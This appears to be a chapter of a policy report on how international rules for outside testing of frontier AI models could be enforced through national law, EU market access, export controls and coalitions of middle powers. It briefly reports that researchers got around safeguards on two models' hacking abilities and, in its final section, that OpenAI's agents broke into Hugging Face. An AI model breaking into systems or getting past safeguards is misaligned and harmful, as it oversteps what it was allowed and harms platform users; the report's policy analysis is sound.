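The Chemical Weapons Convention has all five links. Negotiators in Geneva agreed on the text by consensus in 1992. The United States ratified it in 1997, Congress passed an implementing law in 1998 and the Commerce Department issued regulations in 1999. International inspectors began visiting private American chemical plants in 2000, and a company that refuses them entry risks a civil fine of up to $25,000. The process took eight years even though the American government and much of the chemical industry supported the treaty.

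Both leading countries lack several of these links for the testing rule discussed earlier, which would require outside tests of large models before release.

| Link | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Home state's consent | The US signed the Council of Europe convention but has not ratified it | China ratified the Shanghai agreement, which contains no duty to test |
| National law | No federal duty to test; some states require safety plans, incident reports or audits | Public AI services must pass a security assessment, mostly of their content |
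| Regulator | Federal testers work by agreement with companies; states enforce their own laws | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Inspection | Voluntary access before release | Officials can demand information about a service; no foreign inspectors |
| Penalty | State fines; no federal penalty for refusing a test | Suspension of the service, and fines under security and data laws |

The main gap in the United States is the lack of a federal statute, which several states have begun to fill with their own laws. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Congress is considering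 the FRONTIER Act, which would include outside evaluation. The federal government has opposed much of the state legislation, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

China already has most of what it would need domestically to turn an international promise into a legal duty for developers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must register it if it could influence public opinion. The technical standard for registration requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Most of the questions concern banned political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. The rules do not cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, so they miss some of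 the cases most relevant to an international testing rule. The Chinese government could probably extend the tests to cyberattacks or loss of control faster than Congress could pass a law, but other states would have no way to check the results.

### Promises in Seoul and at the White House

Companies have promised more than any government has required of them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

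METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies, Samsung and the French developer Mistral. Several of the twelve, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, so the deadline seems to have had some effect. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August.

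The frameworks were weak. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded companies' risk management in 2025 and gave none more than 35%. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This weakens the promise when a competitor is moving faster, which is when it would matter most.

Nobody could enforce the promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied it, and the dispute ended there because the commitments did not designate anyone to decide whether a company had broken them.

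Earlier pledges to the White House had a similar record. Researchers led by Jennifer Wang scored 16 companies on the commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was a little over half, but the average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%. The researchers used public evidence, so a company could score low because it had not disclosed its work. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all the signatories whether they would stand by the pledges for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and only some explicitly said yes.

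On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control they endorsed. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

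The Accord's wording is soft. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, points out that the companies only "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls. The one firm promise, which uses the word "will", is to meet regularly about standards. CFIUS may accept a company's promises only if they are effective, verifiable and enforceable. The official thinks the Accord leaves others to create those conditions.

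The administration has since added dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then.

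These steps are easier to check than most of the Seoul promises. An outsider can find out in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but may not learn what the auditor found. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the Accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. It also does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Unlike the Seoul text, it names no level of risk at which a company would hold back a model.

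A public promise can still become enforceable if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats breaking it as deception. In 2012 Facebook accepted a binding order to settle FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It is hard to show that a company broke a vague promise, so the FTC would have a stronger case over a missed December deadline than over a breach of the Accord itself.

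Companies that agree on safety among themselves also run a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warn that their regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law requiring all of them to take the same precautions would largely remove that risk.

### An order that binds no one and a letter that took effect at once

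In June 2026 the US government declined to regulate frontier developers and then, ten days later, shut down two of their models.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified cyber tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits.

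On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use the company's new Fable and Mythos models. This included foreign persons working for Anthropic in the United States. According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department imposed the requirement because researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

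Lutnick exempted some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises, according to DW. The promises are worded hardly more strictly than the Accord's, but Anthropic has a strong reason to keep them because Lutnick had just imposed the controls and could do so again.

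The Anthropic episode shows that the US government can stop a model within a day without a treaty, new statute or vote. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law that carries up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, and a senior official told Congress that the order had needed no review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026).

This power has limits that matter for an international rule. It covers exports and foreign users, so a developer that could verify nationality might have kept selling to Americans, and it does not cover training. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress is considering a bill to give it authority over such use. Mayer Brown therefore calls the letter's reasoning novel, and a customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn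 the letter.

The process was also opaque. Commerce has long sent such letters to chip exporters without publishing them, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented and says that private directives leave industry and the public uninformed. The voluntary framework is also confidential. In September a coalition of groups asked President Trump to make it public, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Other governments cannot accept American testing as equivalent to their own if they can't read the rules.

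Developers themselves have asked for a law. While complying with the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. That month, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines clause by clause. A federal law of this kind would supply most of the links missing in the United States, whether or not the country joined a treaty. It would also make ratifying a treaty easier, because the government would no longer have to promise something Congress had not enacted.

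### Selling models in Europe

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

All providers must keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

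These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies on 2 August 2026. The 2026 delay for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and can order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

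The EU therefore has the last four of the five links for every developer that sells there, whether or not the developer's home state consents. Meta declined to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but the law still applies to Meta.

The AI Act still falls short of the testing rule. A provider can do much of the evaluation itself. The code asks companies with systemic-risk models to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, and nobody has to approve a model before release. The Act's duties also depend on a company placing the model on the market, so a model used only internally may never come under them. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds.

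Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a further difficulty. Their developers may earn little in Europe, and so have little to lose from being excluded, and they cannot recall copies already downloaded. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but Italians could still download the model and run it themselves.

Regulators can also put duties on a developer's customers. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS. If supervisors also told banks to buy only from developers that accept outside tests, the banks would write that condition into their contracts. Such a rule could take effect faster than a new law, but it would cover only models that banks want to buy.

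### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. The UN panel reports that single companies hold at least 80% of the world market at several stages of the supply chain. These companies include ASML of the Netherlands for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan for making leading chips, and Nvidia of the United States for designing them. The top three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory hold more than 60% of that market, as do the top three suppliers of cloud services.

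A government that controls one of these stages can refuse to supply a developer or attach conditions to the sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there. These controls raised costs for Chinese developers but did not stop them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first American limits.

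The United States has also treated chips partly as a bargaining tool. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue, and later agreed to sales of a stronger chip for 25%. Neither deal required Chinese buyers to test AI models. Washington could ask for testing as a condition of sale, and Chinese companies would have some reason to agree while American chips remain better than Huawei's. But China's government would probably object to foreign inspectors, and its chipmakers would gain from a refusal.

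Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that the narrow supply chain would make an international ban on superintelligence enforceable. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites, so a group of states could detect a violation and respond with export controls or sanctions. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. The case for detection is fairly strong, although satellites can show a data centre being built but not what anyone trains inside it.

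Chip controls work best against developers in countries that the United States opposes. They have the same problem as Trager's plan when used against American companies, because the other supplier countries depend on the United States.

### A shared condition for entering the market

In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that middle powers combine their markets and admit only developers that accept independent audits and mandatory testing before deployment. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states. These governments would also pool research money and testing facilities, and prepare a joint agenda for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

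The IMF estimates that these economies produced about 29% of world output in 2025, slightly more than the United States. The EU accounts for most of that.

| Market | Share of the group's GDP | Law on advanced AI models | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 62% | AI Act, with duties since August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Japan | 13% | 2025 law that relies on voluntary cooperation | None |
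| India | 12% | Guidelines, 2025 | None |
| Brazil | 7% | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | None yet |
| South Korea | 5% | General AI law, in force since January 2026 | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| South Africa | 1% | No AI law | None |

Europe would have to be a member, since the other five markets together are smaller than the EU and only one of them, South Korea, has a law with penalties, which are tiny. Japan and India would be the most valuable additions. Japan signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 but not the September appeal. India signed neither. According to The Tribune, India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities. It would probably ask for compute or access to models in return for joining.

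Adding members can make it worthwhile for a developer to comply with a shared rule. Suppose a developer earns 15 a year in the EU, 4 in Japan, 3 in India and 3 in South Korea, and complying would cost it 20. If only the EU enforces the rule, the developer leaves, because it loses only 15. If all four enforce it, the developer stays, because leaving would lose it 25. It would still comply if one of the smaller three dropped the rule, but if two did, the remaining markets would be worth at most 19 and it would leave. Each of the three is therefore tempted to let the others enforce the rule, as in Barrett's model of treaties.

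Outside testing probably costs a large developer much less than the developer earns in Europe alone, but a company might leave over months of delay in a competitive market, the disclosure of trade secrets or the precedent for other countries. A rule that required only tests and reports would need few members, while one that could delay releases for long periods would need most of the group.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has studied why companies often apply European rules worldwide, which she calls the Brussels effect. One condition she identifies for this effect is that a company cannot cheaply treat one market differently from the others. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities largely meet this condition, because the developer tests the same model it sells everywhere. Limits on what a chatbot may say do not meet it, because the company can add a filter for one country.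 The group would therefore have more influence worldwide through tests than through content rules.

#### Whether it needs a UN vote

Each government can pass its own law, and the group's members can agree to recognise one another's test results so that a developer needs only one set. Neither step requires a UN vote. The members could make the agreement through an exchange of letters or a declaration at the Geneva summit, although each parliament would still have to act. Neither the United States nor China could block the arrangement, and no state would be subject to a rule it had not chosen.

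Wider forums could still help with trade law. Under World Trade Organization rules on goods, a regulation based on an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade, though it is unsettled how far those rules apply to AI models. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on imports of shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not others. They accepted a revised version in 2001, after the United States had tried to negotiate with all of them. An AI coalition that had first sought agreement in the UN's Global Dialogue, and failed, would be better able to defend its rule. However, the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a dispute over the rule might never get a final ruling.

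### Retaliation, withdrawal and the missing vote

Recent evidence suggests that the United States is likely to retaliate. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later. That August he threatened new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. The threat to limit chip exports is especially serious for AI, since every economy in the proposed group depends on those chips. The Fable and Mythos order was not retaliation, but it showed that Washington can cut off foreign users of a model overnight.

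A group can resist threats better than one country if its members agree beforehand to respond together. Canada faced the threats over its tax alone. But the EU did not get all its members to support the shipping charge when Washington threatened those who backed it, and the wider group has no common trade policy. South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for defence and would be the most likely to leave. In the example above, the rule fails if two of the smaller members drop out.

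Companies have responded to national and EU rules by complying or by withholding services. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. It has blocked news on its platforms in Canada since August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law, whereas Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

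OpenAI came back to Italy because the changes were cheap to make and other European regulators were watching. Meta stayed out of Canadian news because it earned little from news and the law set an expensive precedent. A frontier developer would lose more by leaving the EU than Meta lost in Canada, so full withdrawal is unlikely. Later releases and weaker versions for Europe are more plausible. The rule would then slow European users' access, and developers from countries outside the group might fill the gap.

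A developer's withdrawal from the group's markets would also do little for safety. If the developer continued at home without tests, its withdrawal would protect the group's customers from the product but not from accidents or attacks that start elsewhere. Market access is therefore a better tool for regulating products than for addressing dangers that arise during training, unless the group requires information about training as a condition of sale.

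The remaining objection is that Americans did not elect the European Parliament, yet a rule written in Brussels can change how a company in San Francisco works. Every importing country does something similar when it sets safety standards for foreign cars, and the company can avoid the duty by not selling in Europe. The objection is stronger against conditions on research and training in the company's home country, since those affect people who will never buy anything in Europe. It could also apply to the United States, whose June 2026 order cut off foreign customers who had no vote on it.

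People outside the home state have a democratic claim too, because they bear some of the risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform's users around the world had no say in how OpenAI had tested them. People have some influence if their government controls access to a large market. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites research that found data centres suitable for advanced AI development in only 32 countries. Most of the countries without them are also small markets. Kenya signed the September appeal, but it could not negotiate strong terms with a frontier developer on its own. Its users would rely on tests designed in Brussels, Tokyo or Seoul, unless Kenya joined early enough to help write them.
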